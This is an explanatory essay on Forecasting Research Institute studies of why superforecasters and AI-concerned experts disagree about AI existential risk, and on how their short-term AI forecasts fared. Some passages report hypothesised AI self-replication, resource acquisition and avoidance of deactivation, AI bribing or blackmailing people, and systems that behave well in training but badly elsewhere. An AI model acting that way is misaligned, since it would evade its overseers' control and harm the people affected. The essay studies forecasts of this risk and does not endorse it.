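The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the theorem, and *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) states it briefly. According to the theorem, people can't disagree if they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, started with the same *prior* (the probability they held before seeing any evidence), and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone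 knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose two doctors each start by giving a patient a 50% chance of having a disease, which is odds of 1. The first runs a blood test that multiplies her odds by four, so she says 80%. The second runs a scan that divides his odds by four, so he says 20%. If each knows where the other started and trusts the other to reason correctly, each can work out the other's test result from the other's new estimate. If the two tests are independent, both doctors then return to 50%.

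The tournament's participants could read each other's forecasts and explanations, so they probably didn't disagree only because they didn't know what the others thought. The assumption about priors is more doubtful. Bostrom and colleagues single it out as problematic and note that people often still disagree after a full briefing and a joint discussion.

Different priors can keep people apart even if they agree about all the evidence. Take a sceptic who starts at 0.1% and a worried person who starts at 25%, which were the two groups' medians at the start of FRI's 2023 follow-up study. Their odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3. Both then learn something that they agree is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, so each multiplies their odds by ten. The table also shows what happens if the evidence points just as strongly the other way:

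| Evidence | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| Alarming, likelihood ratio of 10 | 1.0% | 77% | 76 |
| Reassuring, likelihood ratio of 1/10 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 |

In every row, the worried person's odds are 333 times the sceptic's. No amount of evidence that both people weigh in the same way can change that ratio. The gap in percentage points triples after the alarming evidence, although neither person has made a mistake. The sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach the worried person's starting odds.

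These starting points may be based on experience. A superforecaster may start low after years of watching alarming predictions fail, and an AI researcher may start high after years of watching systems do things that colleagues had called impossible. Each could in principle share that experience as evidence, but neither can convey all of it in a comment on a forecasting website.

### When nobody can prove you wrong

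In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues agree that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing clues about the distant future. But they suggest a less flattering explanation, that people with limited time and attention look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the risk of "embarrassing accuracy feedback" is lower, as it is for questions about 2100.

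Two findings fit this account. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk. An inflated guess could cost them money under reciprocal scoring, so they probably believed their guesses. People who mostly notice the arguments for their own side could easily make that mistake.

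Both findings also have more innocent explanations. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people has no reason to expect anything unusual within two years. Even if she weighed the evidence perfectly, she would give ordinary short-run forecasts and an alarming one for 2100.

The worried participants may have misjudged the others' forecasts because people tend to assume that others think as they do. This assumption is partly reasonable, since a person's own conclusion is some evidence of what others will conclude from the same material. With little other evidence, a participant whose own forecast is 30% will guess too high, and one whose forecast is 0.001% will guess too low. If the least worried participants underestimated everyone else's forecasts by a similar factor, holding an extreme view would explain the error better than being worried does.

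The confirmation account should also apply to the superforecasters, who were no more likely than the experts to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. Even if the account is correct, it explains only why neither group moved and gives no reason to prefer either group's figure. A useful test would be whether the same people, after the same amount of discussion, moved closer together on questions due in 2024 than on questions about 2100, as the account predicts.

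### The 2023 follow-up

Some readers of the tournament's results had a simpler explanation, that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. FRI designed its 2023 follow-up partly to test this. The follow-up used *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents show they can describe each other's views fairly and then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. FRI published a full report in 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

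Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and FRI chose them for their clear reasoning and collaborative manner. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. FRI expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, recommended or approved the domain experts in this group.

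For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. On each call, both people had to summarise the other's position. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of the calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. The sceptics also had material to read on the case for worry, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

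Rosenberg and colleagues report these forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Little of this slight narrowing came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments or the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to pay attention. The participant with the largest drop, from 60% to 30%, was encouraged partly by a public statement on AI risk from leading figures in the field.

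The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%. The same person's forecast was the median before and after the months of argument, and that person lowered it because the recent reaction to AI risk had been more serious than they had expected. The whole fall in the median therefore came from the news, not from anything the sceptics said.

The sceptics' arguments may have had more effect on other participants. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after forum discussions and forecasting exercises made it seem more likely that AI could take over without immediately killing everyone. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that other human species had fared somewhat better alongside *Homo sapiens* than the participant had thought.

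Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The largest increase, from 0.4% to 1.1%, came from someone who had begun to worry about the period when AI is gaining control over people but isn't yet clearly superior to them. Two sceptics responded to other people's opinions, much as Aumann's theorem implies people should. One doubled the forecast they held at the time because most participants were above it. The other increased one part of their estimate, partly because someone else was more worried than they had assumed. Both still finished lower than they had started because of other changes they made.

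The study had no comparison group of people who followed the news without debating, so nobody can say how much the forecasts would have moved anyway. It also can't show how divided people are in general, because FRI chose participants for their opposing views. Only four of the 22 participants began with forecasts between 1% and 10%, and people in that range might have been the most open to persuasion or the best at explaining each side to the other. Recruiting through the funder, Open Philanthropy, may also have narrowed the concerned group, since the people its staff trust to present the case for worry may share one version of it. Sceptics who found that version weak might have responded differently to another.

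### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap, beginning with poor engagement. At the end of the project, they asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said in support of their own view that many things would all have to go wrong by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry relies more on theory than on real examples. The concerned group listed the same arguments for the sceptics' side.

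The sceptics described the concerned group's case equally well. Both groups mentioned the speed of recent progress, competitive pressure to be careless, and the difficulty of *alignment* (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend). The main difference was that the sceptics were much more likely to list the precautionary argument that a danger this large deserves attention even if it is improbable.

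This is rated "moderate" evidence against poor engagement in the report's summary and "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because FRI's own researchers judged how well the summaries matched, and a person can list an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants also said that the other group misunderstood them. In a stricter test, independent judges would try to tell each side's genuine statements from imitations written by the other side.

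Lack of contact with the subject of AI risk is no longer a good explanation for the sceptics' low estimates. The median sceptic spent the equivalent of two working weeks on it, yet the group's median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

### Questions that might change someone's mind

Perhaps the groups disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things to happen by 2030. In that case, they should agree about the long-run risk once they know what has happened by 2030. FRI and the participants thought of about 250 possible *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers might change someone's forecast. FRI asked participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes, and an hour on each of four questions. Participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their forecast of existential catastrophe if it was. FRI then calculated what their forecast of catastrophe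 should be if the answer was no.

A crux is useful to someone only if it could change her mind a good deal and has a reasonable chance of doing so. FRI combined the two in a measure called *value of information* (VOI). If C is the crux and U is existential catastrophe, then:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

Here D(q, p) is how much a person expects her logarithmic score to improve when she replaces an old probability p with a better-informed probability q:

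D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

In the report's main example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%. She finds a question with a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower her forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%.

| Answer | Chance | New forecast | D | Chance × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.1234 | 0.0247 |
| No | 80% | 29.7% | 0.0057 | 0.0045 |

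The VOI is the sum of the last column, about 0.029. If she could learn for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the VOI would be 0.562, so this crux provides about 5% of the maximum. For at least half the concerned participants, the best question in the set provided about 5% of their maximum or more. The equivalent figure for the sceptics was nearly 10%, but their maximum was much smaller because they were already almost certain of the outcome.

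The two new forecasts, weighted by their chances, average 25%, which is the forecast she started with. This has to be true of any consistent forecaster. A sceptic at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later being at 1% or above, because the average would then exceed 0.1%. One sceptic thought there was an even chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded that it must be too low and multiplied it by ten.

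### The best shared crux

Two people can learn the answer to an informative question and still disagree as much as before. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. It is positive if the answer should bring them together and negative if it should drive them apart. FRI measured disagreement by calculating how much each person's logarithmic score would improve by adopting the other's view if the other were right, then adding the two gains.

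The report illustrates a good crux with two imaginary people. Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the chance of doom at 60%, while Bob puts both at 1%. But Bob agrees that doom would be 60% likely if AGI did arrive. Since they agree on how dangerous AGI would be, learning whether it will arrive should remove about 40% of their disagreement.

No real question came close to that. The best one concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". This was the most unifying crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next-best question came first for only seven pairs.

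The report works through the forecasts of a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| *Gap in percentage points* | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22% chance of a yes. Weighting the two gaps by the chances of a yes and a no gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On FRI's logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%.

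Blake's forecast would hardly change in either case. The expected gap shrinks because a no is more likely, and Yael would find several years without these abilities reassuring. If the evaluators did find them, Blake and Yael would be further apart than they are now. The group medians show a similar pattern. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance, compared with a median of 25% in the concerned group.

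FRI also calculated how much the sceptics would expect to learn from the question if they accepted the concerned group's probability of a yes. Their median VOI was then about 120 times as high. So if the concerned group is right about what AI will be able to do by 2030, the sceptics will be far more surprised than they expect.

The question is vague because its rules let the evaluators decide what counts as avoiding deactivation. A model that rents servers from several companies and starts a new copy whenever someone deletes one might count. So might a model that breaks into secure data centres, which would be much harder. The concerned participants also disagreed about whether a yes would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would show that evaluators were doing their job in time for people to respond.

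### What each group would find convincing

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The table shows the median forecasts participants said they would give if various things happened by 2030. The medians at the start of the study were 0.1% and 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds the dangerous abilities above | 1% | 25% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 1.3% | 17% |
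| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.1% | 2% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 0.2% | 40% |

Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The concerned group would be far less worried if alignment researchers became less worried, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all. Learning the answer to that question would be expected to widen the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic by about 10%. The researchers will most likely stay worried, which would make the concerned participant slightly more worried and leave the sceptic's view unchanged.

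Participants may have reasoned that colleagues they trust would change their minds only if they had seen something convincing. They probably didn't mean that they would copy those colleagues. The sceptics' other main questions were about technologies capable of killing everyone and AI systems that seek power in the real world. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment.

The median participant in each group wouldn't change their forecast at all after learning the answers to questions on several popular topics: whether US economic growth had averaged 4% a year, whether the government required safety tests before companies release AI, and whether AI had become a partisan issue.

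These conditional forecasts are shaky, though. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on what they would forecast if two escalating AI disasters occurred, their median was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, which meant the disasters would now lower their forecast instead of raising it. Individual forecasts in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said new AI policies wouldn't affect their forecasts much, yet several lowered their forecasts during the study because of political attention to AI.

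Much of the ranking was also due to chance, because each group had only 11 people. When FRI checked the ranking by bootstrapping, the top few questions stayed fairly stable, but the order of many others changed.

FRI concluded that expectations about 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement. That is true of the questions it tested one at a time, but it didn't ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened together, so the combined effect could be larger than 5%. Adding up the effects of separate cruxes would overstate the combined effect, because many of them would tend to happen in the same circumstances. For example, if AI can copy itself and avoid deactivation, it is also more likely to write and release better AI without permission.

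### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. They nearly agreed on the probability that "powerful AI", which exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, would exist by 2100. The sceptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%.

They also gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The groups expected the danger at very different times:

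| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The totals of 30% and 40% come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding the sceptics' medians for the three periods gives about 40% rather than 30%, because medians don't have to add up to 100%. Either way, the sceptics evidently don't think AI is harmless.

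The similarity arises partly because one category combines very different outcomes. The sceptics gave a slightly higher probability than the concerned group to people using AI to make life miserable by 2100, for example through a surveillance state. But the median probability of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and about 0.02% among the sceptics. Forecasts for 3023 are even harder to test than forecasts for 2100.

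If both groups expect powerful AI this century, the sceptics need a reason to think people will stay in charge long afterwards. FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". Some sceptics pointed to self-driving cars, which can handle most situations but have struggled with many rare ones. They expected AI to leave some important tasks to people in the same way. They also thought that capable robots would arrive much later than capable software, and that AI might run out of useful training data. The sceptics' median probability that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely was about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

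Concerned participants replied that AI wouldn't need robots if it could bribe, blackmail or persuade people to act for it. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so that systems far surpassing people would soon follow.

The groups also disagreed about what goals an AI would have. Sceptics thought an AI could have a huge range of goals, few of which would give it a reason to kill everyone, and some expected AI to learn human values from human data. Concerned participants replied with the argument from instrumental convergence. They added that a system can behave well in training but badly in unfamiliar conditions, because it can imitate people's behaviour without thinking as they do.

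Even agreement on economic growth might not have closed the gap. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. When FRI asked what such growth would mean for the risk, ten participants said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four said it would make no difference, and these opinions did not match the division between the two groups. Some took rapid growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, while others thought it would show that people had controlled AI well enough to profit from it.

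### Different ideas of good evidence

The fourth explanation is that the disagreement goes beyond AI. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, will die out within a lifetime. Given what happened to many large animals when humans arrived, the concerned group thought it was the claim that people will go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than they are.

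One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, described the difference as "default-success" versus "default-failure". A sceptic lists the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are four, each with a 20% chance, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A concerned participant lists the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If there are three, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 0.9³, or 73%, and the risk is 27%.

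These numbers are invented, but they come close to the two groups' real medians, and no single step looks unreasonable. Both calculations multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, but the sceptic assumes that humanity is safe if any step fails, while the concerned participant assumes that it is lost. Asking each person to do both calculations would be a useful check, because anyone who got 0.16% from one and 27% from the other would know that at least one was wrong.

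The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Sceptics doubted that anyone could predict a complicated world through several steps of theoretical reasoning, and they wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first. The concerned group thought that past cases were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI, and that theory was therefore the best tool available. Both groups knew their own methods could fail, since the concerned group recognised that many confident predictions about technology had failed, and the sceptics recognised that sudden changes occasionally happen.

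This helps explain why the participants didn't behave like the two doctors. Aumann's theorem requires people to trust each other's reasoning, and these groups largely didn't. If the second doctor thinks the first has misread her blood test, he learns very little about the patient from her 80% estimate. One sceptic said the alignment researchers' thinking was so different from the sceptic's own that, if the researchers changed their minds, that might not be a reason to do the same.

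Worldview is the least tested of the four explanations. FRI inferred it from participants' comments and from the fact that the other three did not explain the whole gap. It could also reverse cause and effect, since people may distrust a style of reasoning because they dislike its conclusions. FRI suggests checking whether the same people also distrust long theoretical arguments on other subjects, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately.

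The follow-up gives mixed support to the theory that people were looking to confirm their views. Participants could describe the opposing case well, and more than half the concerned group lowered their forecasts, which someone interested only in confirming their fears would be unlikely to do. But a person can understand an argument and still look harder for its flaws than for its strengths. FRI also paid participants by the hour, and most of what they argued about was too far in the future for anyone to check.

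### Other adversarial collaborations

This lack of movement is fairly typical of adversarial collaboration. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects on subjects such as prejudice and attitudes to financial loss. They found that participants rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a more detailed view of when it held.

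Some did change their minds about particular points. One team found that a choice in its own analysis had partly caused a result that contradicted an established model. Another scholar said the data had supported their side and that their opponents were "slow to come around".

Isch and colleagues' survey drew replies only from people whose collaborations had produced a publication or nearly had, and none from people who had abandoned one, so it probably makes the method look more successful than it is. Tetlock also helped run both of FRI's studies and has long promoted such collaborations.

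Even these relatively successful projects had an advantage over FRI's, because the scholars could design an experiment together, run it and see the result before the project ended. FRI's sceptics and concerned group could agree on what to look for, but most of their questions were about what would happen by 2030, so they could not check the answers during the project.

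## How the short-run AI forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The experts did better on the AI questions, but both groups greatly underestimated AI progress.

### Four AI results

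The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to four results:

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
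| *Average probability* | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and a system has to work out each answer instead of choosing from a list. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, from secondary school to postgraduate level. QuALITY tests reading, with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Language models beat the typical forecast from both groups on all three tests, though on QuALITY the experts' forecast was only slightly too low.

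The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians write full proofs for six problems. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, less than three years after the forecasting tournament. The median AI expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

### Where the percentages come from

When a question had a numerical answer, FRI asked each participant for the scores that they thought AI had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of staying below. A curve through these five points gives a probability for any score, including one that nobody had in mind in 2022. FRI's percentages are best understood as the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one or, for the Olympiad, to a gold medal at least as early.

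Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley who has run his own AI forecasting contests, reproduced the experts' MATH forecast in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The AI experts gave an even chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 80%, and a 5% chance that it would be above 95%. A probability of 21.4% therefore corresponds to a score probably in the high 80s.

The Olympiad percentages are less reliable. The superforecasters' 2.3% lies beyond the lowest of the five points, so it depends on the shape of the curve in a range where participants gave no numbers. If a different curve had given 4%, the experts' probability would have been about twice the superforecasters' instead of nearly four times.

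The superforecasters would have done worse on MATH if they had kept their first forecasts. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. They had missed Minerva, a Google model that raised the record from 7% to 50% in July 2022, around the time the forecasts were due. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%.

At least one participant learned from Steinhardt's earlier contest. In 2021 its forecasters predicted a MATH score of 12.7% for the following summer, but the actual score was 50.3%, which the participant called "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters, who barely changed their extinction forecasts, did raise their MATH forecast by the final stage after a new result contradicted it, though not by enough.

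### Money and computing power

FRI also asked how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run, the computation that produces a model. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives the median forecasts for 2024 as $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts from all fields. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Both groups' forecasts were probably too low, though the size of the error is uncertain because Altman may have included more than the final run.

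They also expected spending to grow slowly after that. The table compares their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI:

| | Superforecasters | All experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |
| Spending after six years, as a multiple | 1.5 to 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.9 | 5.8 to 49 |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms, as a multiple | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 4.5 |

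Epoch's figures are projections from past trends, not outcomes, so they can't settle who was right. But the two groups' ranges overlap each other and are nearly all below Epoch's. If Epoch is right, the experts' extra knowledge of AI did little to improve their forecasts here, perhaps because most of this expert group worked on other risks.

### How strongly the results favour the experts

The multiples in the table of four results are likelihood ratios. For example, the MATH result was 2.3 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should multiply the odds favoring the experts by 2.3, which gives the experts about a 70% chance.

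If the four results were independent, she could multiply all four ratios to get about 65, which would raise the experts' chance of being the better guide to over 98%. At the other extreme, the four results might all reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Then she should count only one of the ratios, and the experts' advantage would be a factor of between two and four.

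There is good evidence that the high scores on MATH and MMLU had a shared cause. Steinhardt found that in June 2023 the records on both tests came from GPT-4, with some extra training for MATH. Anyone who knew that a much better language model existed would no longer have been surprised by a high score on the second test.

An invented example shows how quickly the evidence runs out. Suppose the two groups agree that each of the four results has a 60% chance if AI progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. They disagree only about the chance of fast progress, which the experts put at 36% and the superforecasters at 8.5%. Their average probabilities for a result are then almost the same as the real ones. Each time a result comes in, both groups become more confident that progress is fast, and they use this to forecast the next one:

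| | Experts' forecast | Superforecasters' forecast | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 25% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Second result | 53% | 34% | 1.6 |
| Third result | 59% | 56% | 1.1 |
| Fourth result | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |

By the fourth result, the superforecasters have also worked out that progress is fast, so both groups make the same forecast and the result favours neither. The four ratios multiply to 4.2, which is how many times more likely the experts initially thought fast progress was than the superforecasters did. More results of the same kind would not change this product.

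The real results weren't quite that closely linked. A model can get much better at exam questions without being able to write an original proof, and Olympiad gold came well after GPT-4's records. If the three tests count as one surprise and the Olympiad as another, the combined ratio is between 8 and 13.

Even this comparison probably favours the experts a little too much, because the percentages are the chances of a score *at least* as high as the real one, which rewards any high forecast. Someone who was wrongly certain of a perfect score on MATH would have given 100% to "at least 87%" and beaten both groups. A fairer comparison uses the probability of a score close to the real one. If both groups' forecasts form bell curves of the same width, the four ratios fall to about 1.8, 2.3, 1.4 and 2.9, and their product falls from 65 to 16. With the three tests again treated as one surprise, the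 combined ratio is between 4 and 7. The experts' real curves were somewhat narrower than the superforecasters' on MATH and MMLU, which would raise these ratios.

A combined ratio of between 4 and 13 therefore seems reasonable. With that ratio, someone who began undecided would give the experts an 80% to 93% chance of being the better guide to AI progress over the next few years. But the ratio is based on four results that FRI picked out as surprises, and the scored questions included other measures of AI progress.

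Some of the experts' lead might also have come from inside knowledge. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 well before its release, and one participant wrote under Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score. Others who knew it may have answered anyway. There's no evidence that anyone did, but even a few such forecasts could matter in a group of about 30.

More of the tournament's AI questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09, because both groups expected a no. Several years without AGI would therefore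 do little to restore the superforecasters' standing relative to the experts.

### Better, but still too low

All four results happened. The experts' probabilities for them add up to about one, so they expected roughly one of the four to happen. The superforecasters' probabilities add up to 0.4.

If the results were independent, a third forecaster who had given each one a 60% chance would beat the experts by a factor of 65, the same margin by which the experts beat the superforecasters. So the scores are a reason to prefer the experts' AI forecasts to the superforecasters', but an equally good reason to look for someone better than either group.

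In 2023, before the tournament's questions had resolved, Steinhardt compared its forecasts and several others with newer information. He ranked Metaculus's users and himself about equal first for accuracy, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and finally forecasters on the prediction market Hypermind. He used Metaculus's latest forecasts as a stand-in for the truth, which could have favored Metaculus, but its users had also done well on two questions about June 2023 whose answers were known.

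Steinhardt was surprised that the experts did so well. A year earlier he had thought that AI researchers, himself included, were underestimating progress even more than other forecasters were, but he had based that view on hallway conversations. He suspected that experts forecast better when they have to write down a number and can earn a reward for accuracy, and that those who volunteer to forecast are better at it than other experts.

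### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters had also been too low before the tournament. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, they predicted a score of 57% on MMLU for the following summer, and the actual score was 68%. In a comment under *AI forecasting one year in*, one of those forecasters suggested that Hypermind's software contributed by limiting how wide a forecast could be, so people who were very unsure couldn't always show it. But the commenter thought that even without that limit, the MATH result would very probably have been above the top of their own range.

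By 2025 the errors had become smaller and less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results on five tests related to AI research:

| Test | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
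| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. They correctly expected FrontierMath scores to rise twentyfold. These results count against the idea that people always underestimate AI, and against correcting for the tournament's errors by raising every forecast.

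These forecasters had an easier task than the tournament's participants, though, because they were looking about a year ahead rather than two or three. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI also announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered late would have known that a jump had already begun.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a survey that can show whether experts and superforecasters still disagree about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry, superforecasters and the public. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* announced the panel in November 2025 as a three-year project. Because the same people answer repeatedly, FRI can eventually identify who has been most accurate and look at what they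 expect next.

LEAP's panel is much larger than the tournament's group of AI experts and has a different makeup. *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks. More than half came from economics or policy, so an "expert" in LEAP may know a lot about the effects of AI but fairly little about how it works.

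In late 2025, panelists forecast how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute compared this underestimate with those in the tournament.

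The percentage makes the jump look more precise than it was. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each correct answer adds almost seven percentage points. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. The median forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to two correct answers, and the forecast for 2030 to five. The experts' 2026 forecast was clearly too low, but GPT-5.2 solved only three more problems than they expected.

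A second forecast was nearly overtaken while the survey was still open. METR, whose evaluations were the best shared crux in the 2023 follow-up, also measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

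On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by about four-fifths of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected by December, and it was already above the public's forecast. The forecasts could still prove right if progress slows for the rest of the year.

Here the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts. The difference was larger for tasks that take people eight hours, which the median superforecaster expected AI to complete 80% of the time by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. On LiveCodeBench and other questions a few months earlier, FRI had found that the two groups usually agreed, and that the experts tended to expect more progress when they disagreed.

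Specialists and superforecasters have given fairly similar answers even on biological risk, where they were forecasting a danger as well as a capability. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, participants mostly expected AI to need several more years to match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. A leading model appears to have matched such a team before the forecasts were published.

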